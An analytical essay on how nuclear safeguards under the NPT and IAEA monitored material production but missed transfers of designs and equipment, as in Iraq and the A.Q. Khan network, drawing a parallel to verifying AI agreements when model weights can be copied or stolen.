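# Nonproliferation regimes that monitored production but missed transfer, and the lesson for AI verification

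## Making a capability and obtaining it from others

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Almost every state without such weapons has joined it and promised never to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise through safeguards. It audits each state's records of nuclear material, sends inspectors to the sites that hold the material, and leaves cameras and seals there between visits.

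A state can get a nuclear weapon by making one or by obtaining all or part of one from someone else. The treaty forbids both, but the inspections mostly cover the making. Production monitoring is verification that covers the facilities and materials a state uses to make a capability. Transfer is obtaining designs, equipment, material or a finished product from someone else, by purchase, gift or theft. From the 1980s to 2003, a supply network around the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, largely undetected by inspectors.

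Agreements on artificial intelligence could have the same gap. Researchers have looked to nuclear verification for ways to check such agreements, and some have proposed monitoring how developers make AI models. But a finished model is a set of computer files that anyone with access can copy.

### What a nuclear weapon needs

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), a design, and the engineering to turn the two into a working device that an aircraft or missile can carry. The material is the hard part. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached that judgement in *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), and the International Panel on Fissile Materials repeated it in its *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*.

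Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that a weapon needs, and 99.3 percent uranium-238, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Isotopes are atoms of one element that differ slightly in mass. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 2 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to far higher levels for weapons. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium in gaseous form, so that the heavier isotope drifts outwards and the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the uranium very little, so engineers link many in a cascade.

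Centrifuges are hard to operate. According to the political scientist Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), their cylinders spin at 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound, and often crash when inexperienced engineers lose control of them.

Plutonium forms when uranium-238 in a reactor's fuel absorbs neutrons, and a chemical process called reprocessing then separates it from the spent fuel. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* explains that enrichment and reprocessing are the most sensitive nuclear technologies because they can produce material for weapons. Yet most of the world's power reactors could not run without enrichment. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a commercial enrichment plant, if its operators reconfigured it, could produce enough highly enriched uranium for hundreds of weapons a year.

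Even a modest programme is expensive. The summary chapter of *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) estimates that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million. It adds that a larger clandestine programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much and still fail, and gives the example of Iraq, which spent many billions of dollars on several enrichment methods at once. Kroenig lists four methods, including the centrifuge, that Iraq tried without success between 1981 and 1991 before it settled on a fifth.

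All this makes production attractive to monitor. Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, gives two reasons for the IAEA's focus on uranium and plutonium in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). They are hard to acquire, while designing and assembling a weapon is relatively simple, and they are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. The Office of Technology Assessment also thought that production offered the best chance of discovering a secret weapon programme, though it conceded that Western intelligence had missed a large part of Iraq's and warned that modern centrifuge plants could be small and hard to detect from a distance.

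That warning concerns a state that hides its production, but a state with a willing supplier may be able to skip the hardest step.

### What the treaty forbids and what it inspects

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which has eleven articles. The first three set out who may not transfer nuclear weapons, who may not receive them, and what inspectors check.

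Article I binds the nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty defines as those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, and not to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Article II binds all other parties, which undertake not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or receive help in making them.

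Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans practically every way of receiving a weapon or help in making one. A party without nuclear weapons may not accept a bomb, bomb drawings or help from a visiting bomb designer. The ban on giving has more gaps. Article I applies only to nuclear-weapon states, so a non-nuclear-weapon party that gives weapon drawings to another breaks no express term of Articles I or II, at least on a plain reading, although the party that accepts them does. The treaty does not bind states that never joined, such as Pakistan.

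Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon party to accept safeguards for verifying "the fulfilment of its obligations assumed under this Treaty", with a view to preventing the diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons. Under the same paragraph, the inspections cover "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state. That scope is narrower than the first half of the stated purpose, which, read alone, would also cover Article II's ban on receiving help. Under the definitions reproduced in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, source material is essentially natural or depleted uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Neither category includes weapon designs or centrifuges.

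The second paragraph of Article III comes closest to addressing transfer. Under it, parties may provide nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes only if the material will be under safeguards. They may export equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material only if that material will be under safeguards. The rule binds exporters but does not require the IAEA to follow shipments. It also leaves out ordinary industrial goods, such as precision machine tools and high-strength alloys, which a determined buyer can use to build its own equipment.

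Other provisions encourage trade. Safeguards must avoid hampering economic development and international cooperation, and Article IV gives all parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Learning that a country had bought nuclear equipment abroad would not by itself show an inspector that the country had committed a violation.

### Four things that can change hands

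How much work a recipient can skip depends on what it receives. Kroenig, who compiled a record of such dealings from 1945 to 2000, counts three forms of "sensitive nuclear assistance": help in designing and building weapons, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. His scheme has no category for a complete weapon, although that is the first transfer Article I forbids, and it groups the drawings for a plant with the plant itself. For verification, it is more useful to separate drawings from hardware and to add a category for complete weapons.

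| What the recipient obtains | What it no longer has to do | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Design, for a weapon or for a production machine | Invent the thing and discard versions that fail | Build the plants, produce the material, make the weapon |
| Equipment, from centrifuge parts to a whole plant | Design the machines and manufacture whatever it has bought | Find uranium, run the plant, make the weapon |
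| Weapon-usable material | Enrich uranium, or run a reactor and reprocess its fuel | Design and build a weapon around the material |
| Finished weapon | Produce or build anything | Keep the weapon and be able to use it |

A design saves the least labour, and opinions differ on how much. Kroenig reports a belief that Pakistan would have had great difficulty developing its bomb without Chinese designs. The Office of Technology Assessment thought secrecy about designs mattered less, because the basic principles had been widely known for decades and a dedicated programme could work out the engineering details itself. Experienced weapon designers would help mainly by steering a programme away from ideas that do not work. Alex Montgomery, another political scientist, whose work Kroenig cites, raises a related objection that much of the skill in a nuclear programme is tacit, learned by doing the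 job, and a recipient without it will still struggle. Whoever is right, a state that has only a design must still produce material, and inspectors have some chance of noticing that.

Equipment removes more of the early work, especially when the supplier also sends people. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational, so Pakistan gained their experience as well as the hardware. A country that receives a centrifuge plant still has to run uranium through it on its own territory, but it skips much of the research, failed prototypes and machine-building that would otherwise have taken years. This removes many of the early signs that a programme exists.

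A state that imports weapon-usable material skips the hardest stage of making a weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that such imports "would leapfrog the bulk of the international technical controls against proliferation." For planning, the IAEA estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to make a weapon's metal components from plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. Both estimates rest on the generous assumptions that the state has every necessary plant, has tested its processes and has the other parts of the weapon ready. Low-enriched uranium is still useful, because a state with its own enrichment plant can more than double its output of weapon-grade uranium by starting with it instead of natural uranium.

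Secret imports of material are especially hard for inspectors to detect through bookkeeping. A state that removes uranium from a declared plant leaves a shortfall in the plant's accounts, but the state's accounts still balance if it secretly receives the same amount from abroad.

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no reliable evidence that anyone had smuggled militarily significant quantities of weapon material out of the former Soviet Union, and it considered such material extremely hard to get from the countries that had it. Governments have occasionally supplied it, however. Kroenig records three of the four kinds of transfer from China to Pakistan between 1981 and 1986: enrichment technology, a weapon design and significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

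A recipient of a finished weapon would have no production step for anyone to monitor. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that buying a weapon on the black market, or buying ready-to-use material, could be many times cheaper than making it. Kroenig's table of cases contains no example of a finished weapon being transferred. The IAEA's present planning methods do not centre on the possibility either. The "acquisition paths" it analyses for a state end when the state has enough nuclear material, in metallic form, for one weapon.

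Kroenig also estimated how much outside help matters by comparing 156 countries year by year, allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. States that had received sensitive assistance were about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given period as similar states that had not. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme, recipients were a little over four times as likely to do so. When he matched each recipient with the most similar non-recipients, the estimate for all countries rose to more than thirteen times.

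These numbers need caution because only nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of those (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help. The measure also records help only as yes or no, so partial help with reprocessing counts the same as the reactor, reprocessing plant, weapon design and training that France gave Israel. Four of the twelve recipients in Kroenig's table had built a weapon by the time he published, the same three and North Korea. A state's own industrial base had a larger estimated effect than foreign help, both in the comparison of all 156 countries and among the 18 with a weapons programme. Transfer makes a bomb more likely, but most recipients still had much to do and did not finish.

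### A trained model as a transferred product

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers produce the weights by training, in which computers process large amounts of data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, or processing capacity. A common measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, it takes. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has a usable model.

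For an inspector, training at the largest scale resembles fissile material production. It relies on thousands of specialised chips, so it is the expensive step and happens in large installations. Baker builds his analysis on that resemblance. He deliberately covers only one of the many AI activities that carry risks, training models on industrial quantities of specialised chips, and considers how mechanisms built into the chips might verify compliance with the rules that states set for it. One of his sample rules is that developers should stop training a large model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level on an objective test.

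Suppose two states adopt this rule and inspectors can check every large training run in both. A developer in a country outside the agreement trains a model well above the limit, and one of the two states buys or steals the weights. That state's data centres keep running models as before. The inspectors' record of its training runs is complete and correct, but does not include the model because the state did not train it.

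Of the four kinds of transfer, the transfer of model weights is closest to that of a finished weapon. Chips correspond roughly to equipment and training methods to designs, but a state that obtains those still has to carry out a training run. With the weights, it needs only enough compute for inference. Unlike a bomb, weights can be copied while the developer keeps the original, so inspectors counting at the source would find nothing missing.

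## How nuclear safeguards measured production and what they left out

Each non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which places all its nuclear material under safeguards. The standard text, negotiated in 1970 and 1971, is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. Its objective is the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons or unknown purposes, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The main tool is material accountancy, in which inspectors compare the operator's books with what they can count and measure.

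### An inspection cycle

The state first sends the IAEA a report on all the nuclear material that the agreement covers. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and the IAEA uses it to build an inventory. Ore and material still in ore processing do not count. The full procedures start once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The state can ask the IAEA to exempt small holdings, including up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

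For each facility, such as a reactor, reprocessing plant or enrichment plant, the state then supplies design information. This describes the facility's purpose, capacity and layout, how material moves through it, and how the operator measures that material. Inspectors may visit to check the description. The IAEA uses it to divide the facility into material balance areas, zones for which someone can measure all the material that enters, leaves or stays. It also uses it to choose "strategic points", where inspectors will take measurements or install equipment.

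The operator records the weight, composition, origin and destination of each batch in every balance area, along with the calibration of tanks and instruments, and keeps these records for at least five years. The state uses them to report changes in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which those changes happened.

Inspectors check the reports against the records and the records against the material. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. They cannot measure everything precisely. Baker describes how they instead make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch a large removal from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch small removals from many. The random sample can be small even when the store is large. If someone has tampered with one container in ten, a sample of 29 has about a 95 percent chance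 of including at least one tampered container, and a sample of 22 has about a 90 percent chance.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on containment and surveillance. Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and install cameras. An IAEA paper for its General Conference lists cameras alongside monitors for movement, radiation and reactor power. If a seal is intact and the camera recorded nobody opening the store, the last measurement still holds, so inspectors need not repeat it.

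The IAEA model text also limits the inspectors. They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week's notice at most others, though they may carry out some routine inspections unannounced. On routine visits they have access only to the strategic points and the records. At a plant that handles plutonium, their time is capped at 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, in kilograms. For a plant with a yearly throughput of 1,000 kg and a smaller stock, the cap is about 950 inspector-days a year.

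The operator periodically takes a physical inventory, a full count of the material present, and the inspectors verify it. They can then close the balance. The formal result for each balance area is the amount of material unaccounted for, with its margin of error.

### How large a loss the accounts can reveal

The formula is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

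The first three terms give the stock that should be present according to the records, and the last is the stock that the operator and inspectors find. In a reactor, newly formed plutonium counts as an addition, and measured waste and known losses count as reductions. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 990 kg and has 207 kg at the end. It should have 210 kg, so 3 kg are unaccounted for.

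Those 3 kg may never have existed, because every weighing and sample has some error. A little material also always stays behind in pipes and vessels. An inspector has to judge whether the missing amount is too large for error to explain, and whether it is large enough to matter.

The IAEA uses the significant quantity for the second of these judgements. The agency's glossary, as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235, by the IAEA's definition). For material that needs more work before it is usable in a weapon, Baker gives values of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium and 10 tonnes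 of natural uranium. He also reports that critics consider the values too high.

The errors grow with the size of the plant. If a plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and the standard error of its balance (the typical size of a chance discrepancy) is 0.5 percent of that throughput, the standard error is 5 kg. A false alarm means suspecting an innocent state of diverting plutonium, so inspectors want to raise one in no more than 5 percent of years in which nothing is missing. If the errors follow a bell curve, inspectors must then ignore any discrepancy smaller than 1.645 standard errors, or about 8.2 kg.

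If someone does remove plutonium, measurement error can hide part of the loss as easily as it can exaggerate it. For a 95 percent chance that the measured discrepancy will exceed 8.2 kg, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above that threshold. The total is about 3.3 standard errors, or 16.5 kg, which is roughly two significant quantities. A thief who took exactly one significant quantity over the year would have a slightly better than even chance of causing no alarm.

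At a plant a tenth of the size, with the same percentage error, the detectable loss would be about 1.65 kg, well below one significant quantity. Accountancy alone is therefore quite strong at small plants but weak at very large ones, which also need seals, cameras and checks on the movement of material.

The IAEA must also detect a diversion in time, so it schedules inspections according to its estimates of how quickly a state could turn diverted material into weapon parts. Baker gives the usual intervals as one, three or twelve months, with the shortest for material closest to weapon use. The IAEA estimates that converting material already in metal form would take seven to ten days, so even monthly inspections held on schedule could come after the conversion was complete.

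INFCIRC/153 contained none of these numbers. In 1977, the IAEA's standing advisory group on safeguards proposed values for the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the rate of false alarms. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the US-based Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), reports that the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. Baker reports a working standard of 90 to 95 percent for detecting diversion of the most sensitive material. This demanding standard applies only where there is declared material to measure.

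### A purchase of centrifuge parts

A state could declare a research reactor and a small store of natural uranium, but no enrichment. It could then buy the parts for several hundred centrifuges from a foreign dealer and have its engineers assemble them in an ordinary workshop.

Inspectors at a reactor count the fuel, check the seals on the store, close the balance and find nothing missing. They cannot do the same at a workshop whose parts contain no uranium or plutonium, because it has no opening stock, receipts, shipments or closing stock of nuclear material to compare. Better scales or more frequent visits to the reactor would not change that.

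INFCIRC/153's rules for international trade cover only nuclear material, not equipment such as centrifuge parts. A state must tell the IAEA in advance about shipments above a set threshold, which is 1 kg for plutonium and 10 tonnes for natural uranium. Inspectors can then identify the material when the sender packs it or the recipient unpacks it.

A state must give the IAEA the design of a new enrichment plant as early as possible before nuclear material enters the plant, but it does not have to do so when it orders the machines. A separate arrangement with each state sets the exact deadline. Depending on that deadline, a government might be able to buy, assemble and install much of its equipment before it had to describe the plant to the IAEA.

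An undeclared centrifuge plant eventually needs uranium. If the state secretly mined or imported that uranium, its declared accounts would still balance, but it would already have broken its agreement, which required it to declare both the plant and the uranium in it.

Before the 1990s, routine reporting did not cover three activities that matter a great deal to a buyer: manufacturing centrifuges, importing equipment, and doing research or design work without nuclear material. Such design work could include designing a weapon as well as a centrifuge. Baker lists other things that states had to report only after they accepted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997. These include uranium mines and mills, and non-nuclear buildings on the same site as a nuclear facility.

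If the IAEA considered a state's information inadequate, it could ask for a special inspection, which might include places the state had never declared. It first had to consult the state and get its agreement for access, though in an urgent case the IAEA's Board of Governors could demand action without delay. Baker found that in practice states and experts thought such an inspection appropriate only when there was already credible evidence of a violation. If a state's accounts were correct and the IAEA had no outside information, it would therefore have had no reason to ask for one.

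### Why the negotiators accepted the limits

INFCIRC/153 is broader than the practice that grew up around it. It gives the IAEA the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities in the state, which on its face includes hidden material. But the procedures in its second half mostly concern material and facilities that the state has reported. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, says that until the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the agency interpreted its task as checking *declared* material and facilities.

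Baker collected four explanations from specialists for why the negotiators of 1970–71 settled for this. Negotiators expected national intelligence services to discover and report a secret plant, and they thought most countries lacked the skill to build a complete chain of nuclear plants on their own. Inspectors also had no good method for finding hidden plants, and few governments would have allowed them to search. Baker warns that the specialists mostly give little or no evidence, so their explanations are better read as informed reconstruction than as a record of what the delegates thought.

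Governments resisted intrusive inspection partly because they feared industrial espionage, according to histories of the negotiations cited by Baker. Japan pressed for especially strict rules on what inspectors could disclose. Countries without nuclear weapons also worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, and the nuclear-weapon states offered to accept safeguards on their own civilian plants partly to ease that concern. Large producers of uranium and thorium opposed safeguards on mining and ore processing. According to a later IAEA history, governments in the early years would have regarded even short-notice inspections as an unacceptable breach of sovereignty.

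These pressures shaped the agreement, so the IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs and must keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. These terms were reasonable for a government that had nothing to hide and was being asked to open its nuclear power industry to foreign inspectors, and fewer governments might have signed a stricter agreement.

The weak part was the technical forecast that a country could not build an enrichment plant alone. If that were true, the main danger would come from the plants it had bought openly and declared, and accountancy would be the right tool. That reasoning overlooked the possibility that a country could get the difficult parts from someone else. Baker judges that some of the assumptions held for a time, but that the faith in intelligence services was wrong. That faith lasted a long time anyway, and in a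 1983 publication he quotes, the IAEA considered it "probable" that intelligence services would detect the construction of any significant undeclared facility.

### Iraq in 1991

Iraq was a party to the treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and its declared material passed inspection. After a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in early 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq powers far beyond those in the ordinary agreement. The inspectors found a large, undeclared programme to enrich uranium for weapons.

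Baker recounts that some of the secret work had taken place in buildings next to declared facilities. Inspectors had made routine visits nearby for years but had no right to enter those buildings. Iraq had also relied partly on imported technology. INFCIRC/153 did not require it to report equipment that contained no nuclear material, so even complete Iraqi reports would have omitted those purchases.

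Iraq had no supplier willing to provide a whole plant, so its case is mainly about hidden production, with transfer playing a supporting part. It shows that a state could keep correct accounts for declared material while running a serious weapons programme, and that foreign intelligence could miss much of that programme too. The discovery depended on a war, because inspectors would otherwise have lacked access, and probably also the information they needed to request a special inspection.

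According to the IAEA glossary, the discovery of undeclared material and activities in several countries led the agency to consider "the State as a whole" rather than focus on declared sites. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether a state's declaration was complete, meaning that it left nothing out, as well as correct, meaning that everything in it was true. An auditor could have found Iraq's accounts correct even though they were far from complete.

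### Failure, or successful deterrence?

In a July 2011 speech reported in the Carnegie Endowment's *Looking Beyond Iran and North Korea* (2011), Herman Nackaerts, the IAEA's head of safeguards, said the old safeguards system had been "manifestly failing in its primary objective" of detecting activities that raised concerns about compliance. He named Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran, and said the serious cases had arisen in states with few nuclear facilities and had involved exempt or undeclared material.

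The inspection rules help explain that pattern because they send inspectors where the most declared material is. Under the IAEA formula, a site with 50 tonnes of natural uranium and nothing else receives no more than one routine inspection a year, although 50 tonnes is five significant quantities. A country with a large and entirely peaceful power industry can take up thousands of inspection hours. Roberts reports that the number of significant quantities under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the number of inspection days hardly changed.

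Roberts found that the IAEA appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals in all four of the most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity. It detected violations in only one, North Korea, where inspectors had plutonium to measure. Meeting the goals was evidently a poor indicator of whether a country had a secret programme.

In its defence, the system did the narrower job it was designed to do. A government that wanted a bomb could not count on secretly taking material from a declared plant, so it had to look elsewhere. In 2023, Baker reviewed about fifty years of these agreements and found no attempt by any state to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Seven states without nuclear weapons pursued them while party to the treaty, by one count he cites, but none acquired one while still a party.

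This is a good record, though it rests partly on an absence of reports. Baker infers that there were no such attempts because none of the wide range of material he read mentions one, but a perfectly concealed diversion would also go unmentioned. He notes reports of diversions in Yugoslavia and South Korea that were far below a significant quantity. It is also hard to credit inspectors alone for the absence of larger ones. The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", and a government may leave its declared uranium alone because it has a secret source or because it never wanted a weapon.

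Iraq complicates the argument that safeguards deter diversion. After invading Kuwait, its government planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor. According to Baker, it cancelled the plan because coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed, not because of the inspections. By then Iraq was facing a war and had much less to lose from being caught. Safeguards may do little to stop a government in a hurry, even if they deter one that fears the consequences of detection.

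Safeguards still have a deterrent effect, because a state that can't safely divert material from its declared plants has to build a second set in secret. This effect is strongest when the state has to do all the work itself and weaker when it can buy tested designs and machines. INFCIRC/153 did not require states to report such purchases.

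## How stolen centrifuge designs became a supply network

The centrifuge designs that reached Iran and Libya came from Urenco, a company that Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had set up to enrich uranium for their power stations. Abdul Qadeer Khan took the designs to Pakistan in the 1970s. He took no uranium, so even a perfect audit of the nuclear material at Urenco's Dutch plant would have found nothing missing.

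### The theft from Urenco

In 1972 Khan finished a doctorate in metallurgy in Belgium and took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam firm that did engineering work for Urenco's Dutch partner. He worked on strengthening the metal parts of centrifuges so they could spin faster. Breivik and Toft (2007), in *The A. Q. Khan network*, a study for Norway's defence research establishment, found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him there. His thesis supervisor had recommended him because he had the right skills.

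Within a week Khan was visiting Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo. His limited security clearance did not cover the plant, but his employers agreed to the visits and nobody inside kept him out of the more sensitive areas. Officials had granted the clearance partly because they thought his wife was Dutch, though she was a Dutch-speaking South African with a British passport. Because he knew several languages, he also got the job of translating secret documents on Dutch and German centrifuges, including the German G-2, the most sophisticated design of the time. He had 16 days alone with these documents.

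In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services. He was told that Pakistan would need him, but that he should first stay in the Netherlands and learn more. By August 1975 Pakistan was buying enrichment components from Urenco's Dutch suppliers. Khan left at the end of that year, supposedly on holiday, and resigned by letter. Breivik and Toft think he took centrifuge designs, assembly instructions and a list of about a hundred suppliers, though their sources disagree about which designs.

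### Suspicion without an arrest

Breivik and Toft report that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan while he was still at FDO, because he asked technical questions that had little to do with his own projects. Frits Veerman, a photographer at the firm and a friend of Khan's, grew uneasy in 1975 when Khan asked him for pictures of centrifuges and discussed sensitive matters openly with Pakistani visitors. Veerman says he told his superiors. That October, after Khan had reportedly asked suspicious questions at a Swiss trade show, the Dutch authorities insisted that FDO move him away from enrichment work, but they did not arrest him.

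According to Breivik and Toft, American intelligence officials had persuaded the Dutch to leave Khan free so that the Americans could keep watching him. Stop Wapenhandel's *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), a statement by a Dutch campaign against the arms trade, cites a *New York Times* report that the CIA held back his arrest twice, in the late 1970s and in the 1980s. By those dates Khan had already left with the designs. The accounts are hard to reconcile, and much of the evidence comes from what intelligence officials later told journalists.

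BBC journalist Gordon Corera's simpler explanation, in *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), is that hardly anyone believed a developing country could master enrichment. The negotiators of the safeguards agreement had assumed much the same a few years earlier.

Western newspapers began to name Khan in 1978, in articles about Pakistan's secret purchases. The Dutch government's inquiry, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), dates only from almost four years after his departure. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain, a partner in Urenco, about the breach. According to Hansard (1980), the parliamentary record, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that the inquiry had examined how far Dutch officials had understood the significance of what Khan was doing. She could not discuss its findings because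 Britain had received the report in confidence.

The Dutch parliament received an edited version of the 1979 report that February, but the public did not get the report until December 2005. Stop Wapenhandel, drawing on a Dutch radio programme that had obtained the secret text, says investigators knew in 1979 that Khan had had access to the 4-M, a newer Dutch centrifuge then under development. The version for parliament did not mention this.

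This omission confused the history of the P-1, the first centrifuge that Pakistan built in large numbers. Many writers thought it was a copy of an older German model, and in February 2004 the IAEA also equated it with the German G-1. An official who had worked on the Iranian and Libyan investigations told the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel* that this was a mistake and that the machine's "finger prints" were Dutch. Some of its details closely resemble the 4-M. Pakistan's next model, the P-2, also derives from Urenco technology. Its rotor (the spinning cylinder) is made of special hard steel instead of aluminium, so it spins faster and enriches more uranium. The originals stayed in the company's files, so investigators had to work out how much had been stolen from what Khan could have seen and, decades later, from machines found in other countries.

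Dutch courts never settled whether Khan was guilty. In 1983 a court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. According to Stop Wapenhandel, the case concerned two letters in which he asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components. Two years later an appeal court threw out the conviction because he had never properly received the summons. According to the Dutch website Kernenergie in Nederland, prosecutors decided in June 1986 that the facts were too old for a new trial. Khan kept visiting the Netherlands, at least three times with official permission on humanitarian grounds, and cited the dismissal as proof of his innocence.

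### Buying a plant in pieces

Pakistan could not make centrifuges with its own industry. Khan joined its atomic energy commission in 1976 and within a year moved to a separate laboratory that worked only on enrichment, which the government later named Khan Research Laboratories. He also led construction of an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Pakistan was not a party to the NPT and never admitted IAEA inspectors to its centrifuge plants.

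The supplier list was probably as useful to Khan as the drawings. Corera describes how Khan's buyers visited European businessmen at home, showed them a drawing taken from Urenco and asked the price of the part. If a businessman said $1,000 (Corera's hypothetical figure), they offered $1,500. The higher price gave the businessmen a good profit and a reason to keep quiet.

The largest known purchase of this period was about 6,200 tubes of special hard steel. According to a declassified cable in the National Security Archive at George Washington University, a law student at Tilburg identified the supplier as a local company, Van Doorne Transmissie. The Dutch government's public report had mentioned the tubes without naming the company. The student wrote that the firm had delivered them in 1976 without an export licence. According to Breivik and Toft, the authorities had asked the companies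 involved not to export the tubes but had no specific ban to invoke, and the order was too large for the companies to refuse. Dutch courts acquitted Van Doorne and FDO in 1984.

Dutch export rules were weak on technical documents as well as on steel. After the affair, a British minister told Parliament that the Netherlands intended to add documents about the technology of listed items to its export control list, according to Hansard.

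British investigators became suspicious when Pakistan tried to buy electrical equipment whose specifications suited only enrichment centrifuges. In 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment programme. It resumed aid in 1981 because it needed Pakistan as an ally after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Even with stolen designs and foreign parts, the plant at Kahuta was not fully operational until 1984. Centrifuges broke down and had to be replaced, and Breivik and Toft write that Pakistan could not buy solutions to some of its technical difficulties. This supports the earlier argument that much nuclear skill is tacit. But the work at Kahuta gave Khan's laboratory practical experience that it could sell along with the drawings.

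### From importing to exporting

Khan's network shifted gradually from buying for Pakistan to supplying foreign customers as well. In the mid-1980s, according to Breivik and Toft, Western intelligence services were puzzled that Khan had begun to order twice as many components as Pakistan's programme needed. They seem to have assumed that everything he bought was for Pakistan. He already had the suppliers, the shipping routes and a set of working designs, so he could serve a foreign customer by placing a second order with the same suppliers.

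Pakistan had replaced its P-1 centrifuges with the P-2 by the mid-1990s, which left it with surplus P-1s (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006, *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*). Khan could sell these without slowing his own country's programme. He and his colleagues had also published articles in the late 1980s with centrifuge information that Western governments considered secret. Albright and Hinderstein suggest that the articles may have worked as advertising.

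The suppliers had their own reasons to expand. Corera says that several European businessmen attended the first known sale, to Iran in 1987, but Khan did not. Khan received less than a quarter of the proceeds. Corera suspects that the dealers largely drove the sale because they had made money from Pakistan and wanted another customer. Breivik and Toft found that most of the middlemen active in the 1990s had already been investigated or convicted in the 1980s for supplying Pakistan, so European authorities knew many of them by name. Officials were monitoring the dealers' telephones and order books but didn't see that the goods had begun to go elsewhere. Corera considers this a European intelligence failure as much as an American one.

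### The network around 2000

In the late 1990s Libya ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. Each has about a hundred different components, so the order required roughly a million parts. Pakistan's surplus could not cover that, so the network set up production in other countries. Khan also lost his post at the laboratory in March 2001. The next year the network opened one of its largest workshops in Malaysia, and Breivik and Toft describe this workshop as a substitute for the laboratory.

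The network divided its work among several countries, according to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* and the Malaysian police.

| Place | People and firms | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan and people from his laboratory | Designs, manufacturing manuals, surplus machines, dealings with customers |
| Dubai | The businessman B.S.A. Tahir and several trading firms | Orders, payments, repackaging, shipping |
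| Switzerland | The engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco | European components and machine tools, technical supervision in Malaysia |
| Malaysia | Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) | Aluminium parts that do not rotate |
| Turkey | Electrical and engineering workshops | Motors, power supplies and magnets, assembled from imported parts |
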